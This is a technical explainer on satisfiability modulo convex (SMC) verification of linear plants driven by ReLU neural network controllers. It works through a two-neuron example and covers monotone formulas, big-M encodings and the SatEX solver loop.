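# Satisfiability modulo convex constraints for verifying neural network control loops

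## The control loop and the question a verifier must answer

Satisfiability modulo convex (SMC) verification is a method for proving that a machine controlled by a neural network can never enter a forbidden state, or finding a starting point from which it does. It applies to a narrow but common arrangement in which the machine's state follows a linear equation from one time step to the next and the network uses the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The joint behaviour of machine and network then splits into finitely many simple cases per time step. A SAT solver searches through the cases, and a convex optimiser checks them.

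Control engineers call the machine the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers (positions and velocities, say), and the control input u is another (motor forces, say). The plant moves in discrete time steps according to

x' = Ax + Bu,

where x' is the state one step later and A and B are fixed matrices. This covers more machines than one might expect. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, apply SMC to a robot that steers by laser scans, and they note that for some nonlinear robots a suitable inner feedback makes the dynamics linear, so that the equation describes the robot with that feedback in place. For other nonlinear plants, *OVERT* (2021) substitutes an abstraction built only from linear and piecewise-linear relations.

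The controller is a feed-forward network f that turns the state into a control input, u = f(x). Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and applies ReLU to every entry:

y1 = max(0, W1x + w1), y2 = max(0, W2y1 + w2), and so on up to the last hidden layer yL, after which u = VyL + v.

Combining the two gives the closed loop x' = Ax + Bf(x), or x' = g(x) for short. The loop has no external input, so the starting state determines the whole trajectory.

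Some controllers of this kind come from model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem, applies the first input of the plan, and then repeats the process at the next step. Solving the problem at every step can take too long on small embedded processors. One alternative is to compute the answers in advance and store them in a table of regions, which is possible because the MPC law is piecewise affine (a linear function plus a constant on each region). But Li and You (2026) explain in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* that the number of regions grows exponentially with the planning horizon, the input dimension and the number of constraints. A ReLU network is also piecewise affine and can be much smaller than the table. Li and You study the same loop as the one above, and they list networks of this sort running on signal processors,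 FPGAs and ARM chips, in applications including power converters, drones and robot arms. Other networks are trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating an expert. The origin makes no difference to verification, because the weights no longer change.

### Why the loop is piecewise affine

All the nonlinearity in the loop comes from the max. A ReLU neuron has two phases. It is active when its weighted sum is at least zero, and its output then equals that sum; it is inactive when the sum is at most zero, and its output is then zero. Choose a phase for every neuron (a phase assignment) and the max disappears. The first layer becomes D1(W1x + w1), where D1 is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. That is an affine function of x. The second layer does the same to the output of the first, and an affine function of an affine function is affine, so the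 whole network collapses to u = Fx + c. With a single hidden layer, F = VD1W1 and c = VD1w1 + v. The closed loop is then

x' = (A + BF)x + Bc.

The formula is valid only for states that produce the chosen phases. The weighted sum must be at least zero for each active neuron and at most zero for each inactive one. Since the earlier phases are fixed, each sum is an affine function of x, so each condition is a linear inequality in x. The states that satisfy all of these conditions form a polyhedron, which may be empty. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) uses the same algebra to derive the same form for a continuous-time plant. Where a weighted sum is exactly zero, both phases give an output of zero, so neighbouring formulas agree on their common border and the loop has no jump there.

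A network with M neurons has 2^M phase assignments. Many of them usually match no state at all, because their inequalities contradict each other.

### A loop with two neurons

One state and two neurons are enough to show all this, and small enough to check by hand:

x' = 1.5x + u, with u = −h1 + 2·h2, h1 = max(0, x) and h2 = max(0, −x − 1).

With u = 0 the plant is unstable because the state grows by half at every step. The four phase assignments give the following results.

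| h1 | h2 | States with these phases | u | x' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x ≥ 0 | −x | 0.5x |
| inactive | inactive | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | 1.5x |
| inactive | active | x ≤ −1 | −2x − 2 | −0.5x − 2 |
| active | active | none | | |

The last row is empty because h1 is active only when x ≥ 0 and h2 only when x ≤ −1. The remaining three pieces join without a gap because neighbouring pieces both equal 0 at x = 0 and both equal −1.5 at x = −1.

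Positive states halve at every step. Slightly negative states get no correction from the network, so their magnitude grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step until they pass −1, where h2 activates and the network starts correcting them. They never return to zero. A state starting at −0.5 moves to −0.75, −1.125 and −1.4375, then converges to −4/3, the fixed point of the third piece.

Suppose the loop can start anywhere in the interval [−1, 1]. An affine function maps an interval onto the interval between the images of its endpoints, so [0, 1] goes to [0, 0.5] and [−1, 0] goes to [−1.5, 0]. The third piece meets the starting set only at x = −1. The set of possible states after one step is therefore exactly [−1.5, 0.5].

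### Safety over a horizon and safety for ever

Safety is defined relative to a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. The loop is safe over a horizon of T steps if no trajectory from the starting set is in the unsafe set at any of the times 0, 1, …, T. It is safe for unlimited time if no trajectory from the starting set ever enters the unsafe set. Sun and colleagues use this second, stronger notion, so a robot trajectory is safe only if the robot is outside every obstacle at all times. They also aim to compute a set of starting states from which every trajectory is safe, rather than taking the starting set as given.

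The same loop can be safe under one notion and unsafe under the other. In the two-neuron example, let the starting set be [−0.5, 0.5] and call every state at or below −1.2 unsafe. The lowest state the loop can reach is −0.75 after one step and −1.125 after two, so it is safe over a horizon of two. It is unsafe over a horizon of three, because a trajectory that starts at −4/9 reaches −1 at the second step and −1.5 at the third. The proof for two steps is correct, but it does not establish safety at later steps.

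Verifiers usually search for a violation by asking a solver whether any state in the starting set has a trajectory that is in the unsafe set at some time up to T. If the answer is "satisfiable", the solver can return such a trajectory. If it is "unsatisfiable", the loop is safe over the horizon. Barrett and Tinelli's *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* describes this approach for software and hardware, where it is called bounded model checking. For a fixed horizon, the number of cases is finite, at most 2^(MT) combinations of phases for M neurons and T steps, so a computer can in principle settle the question.

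No such finite list of cases covers unlimited time. The usual substitute is an inductive invariant, a set of states that the loop cannot leave in one step. If the set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, checking a single step proves safety for all time. Li and You include this condition in their design problem by requiring Ax + Bf(x) to lie in a chosen set whenever x does.

### What the range of the network leaves out

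Much of the research on neural network verification concerns a simpler property, that the output lies in a set Y whenever the input lies in a set X. For a controller, such a property might be that the motor force stays within limits. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) surveys the methods for this problem and explicitly excludes closed-loop safety. Sun and colleagues consider such properties too simplistic to capture the safety of a physical system, and the two-neuron loop supports their view.

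The range of a controller's outputs on the starting set does not determine whether the loop stays bounded. On the starting set [−1, 1], the example network produces outputs between −1 and 0, and a controller that always outputs 0 also stays within this range. With the example network, a state that starts at 1 halves at each step. With the constant controller, the loop is x' = 1.5x, and the same state grows to 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on without limit.

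Combining the network's output range with the plant equation gives a correct but loose bound. If x is between −1 and 1 and u is between −1 and 0, then 1.5x + u is between −2.5 and 1.5. This interval is twice as wide as the true one, [−1.5, 0.5], because it includes combinations of x and u that never occur. For example, reaching 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = 0, but this network outputs −1 at x = 1. The output range doesn't show which state produces each output. If the unsafe states were those at or below −2, this calculation would raise a false alarm at the first step.

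The problem gets worse over successive time steps. The range property covered inputs in [−1, 1], but after one step the state may already be at −1.5, where the property no longer applies. A new range computed for the enlarged set includes the error from the first. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, identifies this as a fundamental difficulty of feedback, because the network's output influences its next input and any looseness in the bounds compounds from step to step. He also notes that some earlier methods for closed loops add looseness by letting the controller output its extreme values at every state.

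Tools built to verify networks in isolation can still work here if they analyse the composed map g instead of f alone. The plant equation is affine, so a tool can treat it as one more layer. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) do this with a current verifier in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. SMC also keeps the plant and network in one formula, which preserves the relation between x and u.

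### The solvers

A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables can only be true or false, and either finds values that satisfy it or reports that none exist. The formula is usually a list of clauses that must all hold, each a set of alternatives such as "b1 is false or b2 is false". The number of possible assignments doubles with every variable, but modern solvers handle very large formulas from chip design and software checking. In the example loop, two Boolean variables can record whether h1 and h2 are active.

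A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a disc is convex and a crescent is not. A convex program is the problem of finding a point with real coordinates that satisfies a collection of convex constraints, often the one that minimises a convex function. Linear equations and inequalities are the simplest constraints. In the example loop, we can ask whether some start in [−1, 1] leads to a state at or below −1.2. With both neurons inactive, the constraints are −1 ≤ x ≤ 0, x' = 1.5x and x' ≤ −1.2, and x = −0.9 satisfies them. With h1 active and h2 inactive, they become 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, x' = 0.5x and x' ≤ −1.2, which no x satisfies. Both problems are easy for the optimiser because the phases are already fixed.

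Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) joins the two kinds of reasoning. Its formulas can combine Boolean variables with statements such as x ≥ 0, whose meaning is fixed by a background theory (here, arithmetic on real numbers). Barrett and Tinelli describe the dominant design, the "lazy" approach, in which a SAT solver handles the true-or-false structure and a specialised theory solver handles plain lists of such statements. Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2018), in *SMC*, use a convex optimiser as the theory solver. They admit only convex constraints because no algorithm can decide every formula with general nonlinear real constraints, while the time to check a list of convex constraints grows only polynomially with the number of constraints and variables.

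### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if the modelled loop is safe whenever the verifier returns "safe". It is complete if it always terminates with an answer and returns "safe" whenever the modelled loop is safe. A verifier with both properties is always correct. If the modelled loop is unsafe, the verifier must return "unsafe", because completeness guarantees an answer and soundness rules out "safe".

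Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A program that never returns "safe" is sound. Ordinary testing is complete if one declares the loop safe whenever the tests find no violation, because tests cannot find a violation where none exists. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) make this point about searches for bad inputs in *No Soundness in the Real World*. But such testing is not sound. Suppose the two-neuron loop starts in [−1, 1] and states at or below −1.49 are unsafe. Only starts below about −0.993, a third of one per cent of the interval, lead to an unsafe state in one step, so a hundred random tests would miss them all about seven times in ten.

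Authors define soundness and completeness differently. Liu and colleagues include in completeness the requirement that reported violations are real, and they treat termination as a separate property. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) includes the requirement that violations are real in soundness, and termination in completeness. A tool that meets all these conditions is sound and complete under either set of definitions, but a claim that a tool is "sound" alone can mean different things in different papers.

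Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers analyse a model of the network that uses exact real numbers, while the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic and may behave differently. Even for the exact network, it is hard to test whether a verifier is sound, because the right answer may be unknown when no tool finds a violation on a difficult problem. For *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN therefore contributed a benchmark with planted violations that standard search methods struggle to find. Because these problems are known to be unsafe, a verifier that returns "safe" on one of them has a bug.

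## Writing the loop as a formula

Before an SMC solver can search for a violation, the closed loop and the violation must be written as a monotone SMC formula. Shoukry and colleagues first defined this type of formula in a 2017 conference paper, and their longer 2018 article added the proofs.

### Monotone formulas

A monotone SMC formula is a list of clauses, like the input of a SAT solver, but the alternatives in a clause can also be convex constraints. Each alternative is one of the following:

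- a Boolean variable b or its negation ¬b (the constants "true" and "false" are also allowed);
- an inequality f(x) ≤ 0 or f(x) < 0, where f is a convex function, meaning that the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph;
- an equation h(x) = 0, where h is affine.

A clause may also be a linear condition on Boolean variables with integer coefficients. For example, b1 + b2 + b3 = 1, with "true" counting as 1, means that exactly one of the three variables is true.

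The grammar has no negated convex constraints, and this is what makes a formula monotone. Shoukry and colleagues illustrate the reason with a formula in one Boolean and two real variables, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

b ∧ (x1² + x2² − 2x1 − 1 ≤ 0) ∧ (¬b ∨ (x1² + x2² − 1 ≥ 0)).

The clause b makes b true, so x1² + x2² − 1 ≥ 0 must hold, which keeps the point out of the interior of the unit disc around the origin. The remaining clause confines the point to a disc of radius √2 around (1, 0). The points that satisfy both constraints form a crescent. It contains (0, 1) and (0, −1) but not their midpoint (0, 0), so the remaining problem is not convex, even though the only Boolean variable already has its value. The nonconvexity comes from x1² + x2² − 1 ≥ 0, which is the negation of the convex constraint x1² + x2² − 1 < 0.

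The ban on negating convex constraints doesn't limit what can be expressed with linear constraints, because the negation of a linear inequality is another linear inequality, and the negation of an equation is a choice between two strict inequalities. The ban matters when a set has a curved boundary. For example, if a robot must stay inside a disc, a violation is a state outside it, which the grammar cannot express. The engineer then has to replace the disc with a polygon that fits inside it and prove the stricter property. If the robot must instead stay out of the disc, a violation is a state inside it, and the formula can use the disc as it is. An earlier solver, CalCS, accepted negated convex constraints, but it approximated them conservatively and so could not settle every formula.

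### Why finitely many convex programs are enough

Shoukry and colleagues prove that finitely many convex programs decide any monotone formula φ. The proof starts by replacing every convex constraint gi in φ with a new Boolean variable ai. This gives a purely Boolean formula φB. Implications then tie the new variables to their constraints:

φ' = φB ∧ (a1 → g1) ∧ (a2 → g2) ∧ …

The implications require gi to hold when ai is true, but gi may hold or fail when ai is false. It remains to show that φ' has a solution exactly when φ does.

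In any solution of φ', some ai may be false even though x satisfies gi. Switching every such ai to true cannot make a clause of φB false, because φ contains no negated convex constraints and so ai never appears negated in φB. After the switch, ai is true exactly when gi holds, so the values of b and x also satisfy φ. Conversely, any solution of φ becomes a solution of φ' if each ai takes the truth value of gi.

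Once every Boolean variable in φ' has a value, each implication with a true ai reduces to the constraint gi, and the rest hold automatically. The remaining convex constraints form a single convex program. Since φB has finitely many satisfying assignments, there are finitely many programs to check. The argument would fail with negated constraints, because a false ai would then have to enforce the negation of gi, as in the crescent.

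Shoukry and colleagues also prove the converse. If a formula over Boolean variables and nonlinear real constraints is satisfiable exactly when at least one of r convex programs has a solution, then there is a monotone SMC formula for the same problem. One compact way to build it is to give each program j its own Boolean variable bj, add the clause b1 ∨ b2 ∨ … ∨ br, and attach each constraint g of program j through an implication bj → g. Monotone formulas are therefore the most general ones that can be decided by solving a finite number of convex programs. The theorem doesn't limit the formula's length, though, and a problem that reduces to a million programs may need an enormous formula.

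### One step of the loop

Sun and colleagues use formulas of this kind to check whether the loop can move from one region to another in a single step. The real-valued variables are the state x, the next state x', the control input u and, for every neuron, its weighted sum z and its output y. One Boolean variable b per neuron records the ReLU phase and is true when the neuron is active. The table gives the query line by line, and its right-hand column shows each line for the two-neuron loop introduced earlier, with start region [−1, 1] and target x' ≤ −1.6.

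| Part | General loop | Two-neuron loop |
|---|---|---|
| Start region | Px ≤ p | −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
| Target region | Qx' ≤ q | x' ≤ −1.6 |
| Plant | x' = Ax + Bu | x' = 1.5x + u |
| Weighted sums | z = W1x + w1 in the first layer, then z = Wy + w with y from the layer before | z1 = x, z2 = −x − 1 |
| Network output | u = Vy + v, with y from the last hidden layer | u = −h1 + 2·h2 |
| Active neurons | b → (y = z ∧ z ≥ 0) | b1 → (h1 = z1 ∧ z1 ≥ 0), b2 → (h2 = z2 ∧ z2 ≥ 0) |
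| Inactive neurons | ¬b → (y = 0 ∧ z < 0) | ¬b1 → (h1 = 0 ∧ z1 < 0), ¬b2 → (h2 = 0 ∧ z2 < 0) |

For their robot, Sun and colleagues add a line that computes the laser scan from the robot's position, and the network takes the scan as input instead of x.

Each implication is shorthand for two clauses. For example, b → (y = z ∧ z ≥ 0) stands for ¬b ∨ (y = z) and ¬b ∨ (z ≥ 0). Every ReLU therefore adds four clauses. The formula is monotone because only Boolean variables appear negated. The sign conditions on z are essential. Without z ≥ 0, a solver could treat a neuron as active when its weighted sum is −3 and give it an output of −3, which a ReLU never produces. Using z < 0 rather than z ≤ 0 is less important, as it only ensures that each state has exactly one phase assignment.

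In the two-neuron query, suppose that b1 and b2 are both false. The constraints reduce to −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, x < 0, −x − 1 < 0, x' = 1.5x and x' ≤ −1.6. The last two require x to be at most about −1.07, but −x − 1 < 0 requires x > −1, so this program has no solution. The programs for the other three phase assignments have no solution either, since the loop maps [−1, 1] exactly onto [−1.5, 0.5]. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, and no state in [−1, 1] can reach −1.6 or below in one step. The interval [−2.5, 1.5], computed from the network's output range alone, is too loose to rule this out.

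### Several steps

Unrolling extends the query to k steps. The formula contains states x0, x1, …, xk and a separate copy of the plant and network constraints for each step. The start region restricts only x0. All copies use the same weights, but each has its own Boolean variables because a neuron can change phase from one step to the next. For a plant with n state variables and m inputs and a network with M neurons, the formula grows as follows.

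| | k steps | Two-neuron loop, k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real variables | (k + 1)n + km + 2kM | 7 | 19 | 61 |
| Boolean variables | kM | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Phase assignments | 2^(kM) | 4 | 64 | 1,048,576 |

The formula grows linearly with the number of steps k, while the number of phase assignments grows exponentially. In the two-neuron loop, a trajectory that starts at or above zero keeps the same phases at every step, and one that starts below zero changes phase at most once, when h2 activates. Trajectories from the start region [−1, 1] therefore produce only 5 of the 64 possible assignments over three steps and 12 of the 1,048,576 over ten. The solver must rule out the rest without checking them one by one.

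Other verifiers also unroll the loop. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) builds a graph in which each step's copy of the controller and plant passes its state to the next copy. *BernBRS* (2026) turns the chain into a single network, for controllers whose activations are Bernstein polynomials rather than ReLUs. Extra neurons carry the state unchanged past the controller's layers, and each plant step merges with the first layer of the next controller copy. The merged network computes exactly the same function as the loop on the chosen input box.

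To keep long horizons manageable, *OVERT* breaks the chain at chosen steps. At each one, it computes an explicit set containing every state the loop can be in and starts a new formula from this set. The shorter formulas are easier to solve, but the set usually also contains states that the loop cannot reach, so the analysis is no longer exact.

### Unsafe sets with several pieces

A target region given by Qx' ≤ q is a single polyhedron. Real unsafe sets often consist of several, such as a number of separate obstacles. Suppose that the unsafe set is the union of r polytopes, where polytope i contains the states with Pix ≤ pi. For a horizon of T steps, add a Boolean variable c(t, i) for every time t from 0 to T and every polytope i, together with the implications

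c(t, i) → Pixt ≤ pi

and one clause that lists all the c(t, i) as alternatives. At least one of them must then be true, so the trajectory must be in at least one polytope at some time. This adds (T + 1)r Boolean variables. An obstacle that is not convex fits the same scheme after the engineer has cut it into convex pieces.

Suppose the start region of the two-neuron loop is [−0.5, 0.5] and the unsafe states are those at most −1.2 or at least 2. A horizon of three steps then needs eight additional Boolean variables. The formula is satisfiable, and one solution is the earlier trajectory from −4/9 to −1.5, with c(3, 1) true because the state at time 3 is below −1.2.

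*OVERT* avoids the long clause by checking time steps in order and stopping at the first violation. This takes up to one query per step, but it finds an early violation with a short formula.

Shoukry and colleagues use almost the same unrolled formula to plan a robot's path around obstacles. Their formula leaves out the network, so the solver can choose each input ut within a limit, and a satisfying assignment is a usable plan. In verification, the layer equations determine ut from xt, and a satisfying assignment is a trajectory along which the controller fails.

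### The mixed-integer alternative

The best-known alternative is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is a linear program in which some variables may only take integer values, here 0 or 1. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, encode neural controllers in this way. Suppose that a neuron's weighted sum z always lies between zmin and zmax. Its output y then satisfies

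y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z − zmin(1 − b), y ≤ zmax·b, with b equal to 0 or 1.

If b = 1, the inequalities y ≥ z and y ≤ z give y = z, and y ≥ 0 makes z non-negative. If b = 0, the constraints give y = 0 and z ≤ 0. The remaining inequality (y ≤ zmax for b = 1, and z ≥ zmin for b = 0) has no effect as long as the bounds are correct. Modellers who don't know the bounds often use one large constant M instead, which is why the encoding is called "big-M".

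Shoukry and colleagues object that big-M can change the meaning of a formula. Their example is the clause ¬b ∨ (x − 3 < 0), for which the usual encoding is

x − 3 < (1 − b)·M.

Here M is the large constant, not the number of neurons. If b = 0 and x = M + 3, the clause holds because b is false, but the encoded inequality becomes M < M, which is false. This happens for every M, so the encoding always excludes some valid solutions. A verifier that uses it to search for violations can therefore miss one and report an unsafe loop as safe.

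The counterexample works only because x can be arbitrarily large. If x never exceeds 10, then M = 8 makes the encoding exact. Schwan and colleagues prove the corresponding result for ReLU networks whose inputs lie in a closed and bounded polyhedron. The layers are continuous, so every weighted sum has finite bounds, and with valid bounds the inequalities describe the network exactly. Interval arithmetic can compute such bounds. Tighter bounds can shorten the search without changing the answer. Most control problems have a bounded start region, so the objection matters little for the loops considered here.

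The bounds must be valid at every step. In the two-neuron loop with start region [−1, 1], the weighted sum of h2 is −x − 1, which lies between −2 and 0 at the first step. After that step the state may be as low as −1.5, so the sum may be as high as 0.5. If a modeller reuses zmax = 0 for the second step, the inequalities allow only states x1 ≥ −1. The program then excludes the step from −0.9 to −1.35, and a solver searching for states at or below −1.2 at time 1 would wrongly find none. SMC needs no such bounds, so it avoids this kind of mistake.

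On an unbounded domain, the limitation belongs to linear encodings rather than to mixed-integer encodings in general. Zadik, Lubin and Vielma (2021), in *Shapes and recession cones in mixed-integer convex representability*, explain that a linear encoding can only combine pieces that extend to infinity in the same directions. In the example (with ≤ in place of <), b = 1 leaves the half-line x ≤ 3 and b = 0 leaves the whole line, so no linear encoding is exact. Convex encodings are free of this restriction. Lubin, Zadik and Vielma (2017), in *Regularity in mixed-integer convex representability*, show that any finite union of closed convex sets has an exact encoding with convex constraints and 0–1 variables. For the example, two auxiliary variables r and s are enough:

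s ≥ 0, s ≥ x − 3, r ≥ 0, s² ≤ r(1 − b).

If b = 1, then s must be 0, which gives x ≤ 3. If b = 0, r can be as large as s² requires, so x is unrestricted. Shoukry and colleagues are right that big-M cannot encode their clause, but they go too far in suggesting that any mixed-integer convex program must approximate such clauses. Conversely, they prove that every mixed-integer convex feasibility problem has an equivalent monotone SMC formula. The two forms can therefore express the same problems, at least when all inequalities are non-strict.

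The remaining differences are numerical and practical. Sun and colleagues prefer SMC because big-M encodings can be numerically unstable. If M is 1,000,000 and the solver accepts b = 0.000001 as zero, then y ≤ M·b lets a supposedly inactive neuron output 1. Tight bounds reduce this problem. Some teams also find the mixed-integer form faster, including the *OVERT* team, which switched to it from Reluplex, an early solver built for ReLU networks. However, Akinwande and colleagues report that mixed-integer encodings do not scale to large networks.

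### Which networks and plants fit

Any activation function made of finitely many linear pieces can be written in the grammar. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small slope such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero, so its encoding uses y = 0.01z in place of y = 0 in the inactive phase. Max-pooling outputs the largest of the numbers z1, …, zp. Its encoding combines the inequalities y ≥ z1, …, y ≥ zp with the clause (y = z1) ∨ … ∨ (y = zp).

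Saturation matters in control because a motor cannot exceed its maximum force. It cuts a value v off at a lower limit a and an upper limit c, and Schwan and colleagues build it from two ReLUs:

c − ReLU(c − (ReLU(v − a) + a)).

With limits −1 and 1 and v = 3, the inner ReLU gives 4 and the outer one gives ReLU(1 − 3) = 0, so the result is 1, which is correct. Schwan and colleagues also cover MPC laws that come from quadratic programs, so a formula can contain both the original controller and the network that imitates it.

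The plant matrices A and B may change from step to step, since each step has its own copy of the plant equation. *BernBRS* allows this and gives the example of a nonlinear plant linearised along a planned trajectory. In that case, the proof covers only the linearised loop, and the real plant may deviate from it. The formula can also include a bounded disturbance as an extra variable in each step if its possible values form a convex set.

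Piecewise-affine plants, which follow different affine equations in different regions or modes, need one Boolean variable per mode and step. Shoukry and colleagues encode a spacecraft docking mission this way. Its equations of motion change when the two craft join, because the mass changes. General convex constraints are useful in this example because the approaching craft must stay inside a cone-shaped line of sight and below a speed limit during docking, and both conditions are convex but not linear. A ReLU loop with polyhedral regions needs only linear constraints.

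A nonlinear plant also fits if an inner feedback loop makes its dynamics linear, as Sun and colleagues note for some robots. The start region, the unsafe set and any limits on the input must then be expressible in the new coordinates. This can fail even for a simple limit on motor force, because the feedback may turn it into a curved, non-convex one.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so any formula that restricts it to a bounded set leaves out possible values, and safety has to be stated as a probability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) still use SMC for this case in *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers*. They use their formulas to compute upper bounds on the probability of moving between regions, then use these bounds to find starting states that are safe over a fixed horizon with a chosen confidence.

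Sigmoid and tanh, two smooth S-shaped activation functions, cannot be encoded exactly in a monotone formula. For each assignment of the Boolean variables, such a formula describes a convex set, so the points (z, y) it allows form a finite union of convex sets. The graph of tanh contains no straight segment, so its only convex subsets are single points, and finitely many points cannot make up the whole curve. Adding variables does not help, because the projection of a convex set is convex.

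Smooth activations such as sigmoid and tanh are also harder than ReLU in a more basic sense, because it is not known whether any algorithm can always verify networks that use them. Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so it may take exponential time, but an algorithm can always finish. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that an algorithm for verifying networks with sigmoid and tanh neurons exists if and only if one exists for deciding all statements about real numbers that involve addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether the second algorithm exists. *Verisig* (2018) notes that reachability for sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, a number theory conjecture about algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials, holds. *On the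 elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, March 2026) gives a new proof that the algorithm Tarski asked about exists, but the proof still assumes Schanuel's conjecture.

General nonlinear plants pose the same problem as smooth activations, since a term such as the sine in a pendulum's equation also has a curved graph. *OVERT* handles both by enclosing each curve between piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds. It uses auxiliary variables to split a complicated expression into elementary functions, then bounds each one. In one of its examples, with two line segments on each side of zero, the upper bound on tanh at 0.794 is 0.794, while the true value is about 0.661. More segments narrow the gap but add more cases to the formula. Because the bounds contain the true curve, an "unsatisfiable" answer also holds for the original loop. However, the solver may return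 "satisfiable" because of values that lie between the bounds but off the curve, in which case the reported violation does not exist.

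## How the solver decides the formula

A monotone formula reduces to finitely many convex programs, but for all except very small networks there are too many to solve them all. An SMC solver is designed to avoid solving most of them. Whenever a program has no solution, the solver identifies which constraints conflict and excludes that combination, which usually rules out many other programs too.

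The solver's design goes back to CalCS, which Pierluigi Nuzzo and three co-authors presented in 2010. CalCS paired a SAT solver with a convex optimiser and used duality theory to explain why a convex program had no solution. For SMC, Shoukry and colleagues, including Nuzzo, kept this pairing, restricted the input to monotone formulas and added new ways to compute the explanations. They call their solver SatEX.

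### The loop

SatEX works as follows.

1. Replace every convex constraint gi with a Boolean variable ai. This gives the Boolean formula φB from the earlier proof.
2. Run the SAT solver on φB. If φB has no satisfying assignment, return "unsatisfiable". Otherwise, collect the constraints whose ai is true.
3. Run the convex optimiser on these constraints. If some x satisfies them all, return "satisfiable" together with x and the Boolean values.
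4. If no x does, build a conflict clause, which states that certain of these ai cannot all be true. Add it to φB and return to step 2.

For a ReLU formula, step 2 amounts to guessing a phase for every neuron. φB contains neither the weights nor the plant equation, so the first guess is arbitrary and all the arithmetic happens in step 3.

There, SatEX gives each constraint a slack variable si, which measures by how much the constraint fails, and solves

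minimise |s1| + |s2| + … + |sL| subject to gi(x) ≤ si for every i,

with hi(x) = si for equations. This problem always has a solution, because large enough slacks satisfy any constraints. The minimum is zero exactly when the original constraints can all hold, provided that strict inequalities count as met on their boundary. That reading is harmless for a ReLU, since both phases give an output of zero there.

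In the two-neuron query from the previous section (start in [−1, 1], target x' ≤ −1.6), the lowest next state reachable with both neurons inactive is −1.5, which misses the target by 0.1. The smallest slack that closes this gap is 0.05, which lets h2 be −0.05 instead of 0. The network doubles h2, so u becomes −0.1 and x' reaches −1.6 from x = −1. Because the minimum total slack is above zero, the constraints conflict. Optimisers work in floating-point arithmetic, so SatEX accepts any total up to a small tolerance δ, and a "satisfiable" answer is reliable only to within δ. In this example, a δ of 0.05 would produce a false alarm.

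Each round of the loop either returns an answer or adds a clause that excludes the current assignment. Since φB has finitely many assignments, the loop must end. In the worst case it runs once for every satisfying assignment of φB, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of convex constraints. For a ReLU formula, φB has at least one satisfying assignment for each of the 2^M phase assignments.

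There can be more than 2^M satisfying assignments, because the SAT solver may set an ai to true when no clause requires it. A neuron has four constraints, two for each phase, and its phase forces only two of the four variables to be true. That leaves eight satisfying assignments per neuron instead of two, or 64 instead of 4 for the two-neuron query. An implementation can avoid the extra assignments by setting ai to true only where a clause needs it. The 2^M assignments are harder to avoid, because the problem is NP-complete. In practice, the number of assignments the solver has to check depends on how many each conflict clause excludes.

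### The two-neuron query, solved

Suppose the SAT solver starts by making both neurons active. The run then goes as follows, where b1 and b2 are true when h1 and h2 are active.

| Round | h1 | h2 | Requirements that clash | Clause learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | active | active | x ≥ 0 and x ≤ −1 | ¬b1 ∨ ¬b2 |
| 2 | active | inactive | x' = 0.5x, x ≥ −1 and x' ≤ −1.6 | ¬b1 ∨ b2 |
| 3 | inactive | inactive | x' = 1.5x, x ≥ −1 and x' ≤ −1.6 | b1 ∨ b2 |
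| 4 | inactive | active | x' = −0.5x − 2, x ≤ −1 and x' ≤ −1.6 | b1 ∨ ¬b2 |

No values of b1 and b2 satisfy all four clauses, so the SAT solver finds φB unsatisfiable and the run ends with the answer "unsatisfiable".

Learning has not reduced the work so far, since the solver tried all four phase assignments. It helps when the formula covers several time steps. The first clause, "not both active", follows from the definitions of the two neurons, without using the start region or the target, so it holds at every step. A two-step unrolling has 16 phase assignments. Adding the clause at both steps leaves three possible phase pairs per step instead of four, or 9 assignments in total. Over ten steps, the clause cuts the number of assignments from 1,048,576 to 59,049.

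Other clauses link neighbouring steps. If h1 is active and h2 inactive, the state halves and stays non-negative, so h1 must be active at the next step too. If both are inactive, the state stays negative, so h1 cannot become active. These two clauses also hold at any time, and they reduce the 9 assignments to 6. Only 4 of the 6 occur. In the other two, h2 starts active and then becomes inactive, which is possible only from states below −2. The clause that rules them out depends on the start region, so the solver cannot copy it to later steps.

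SatEX's published loop adds each clause only for the step where the conflict arose, so an engineer would have to add the copies. The engineer would first need to check which constraints caused the conflict. For example, the failure in round 1 has a second explanation. With both neurons active, x' = −1.5x − 2, and x ≤ −1 makes this at least −0.5, which misses the target. This explanation leads to the same clause, ¬b1 ∨ ¬b2, but it depends on the target. If the solver found this explanation first, it wouldn't justify using the clause at a step where the target doesn't apply.

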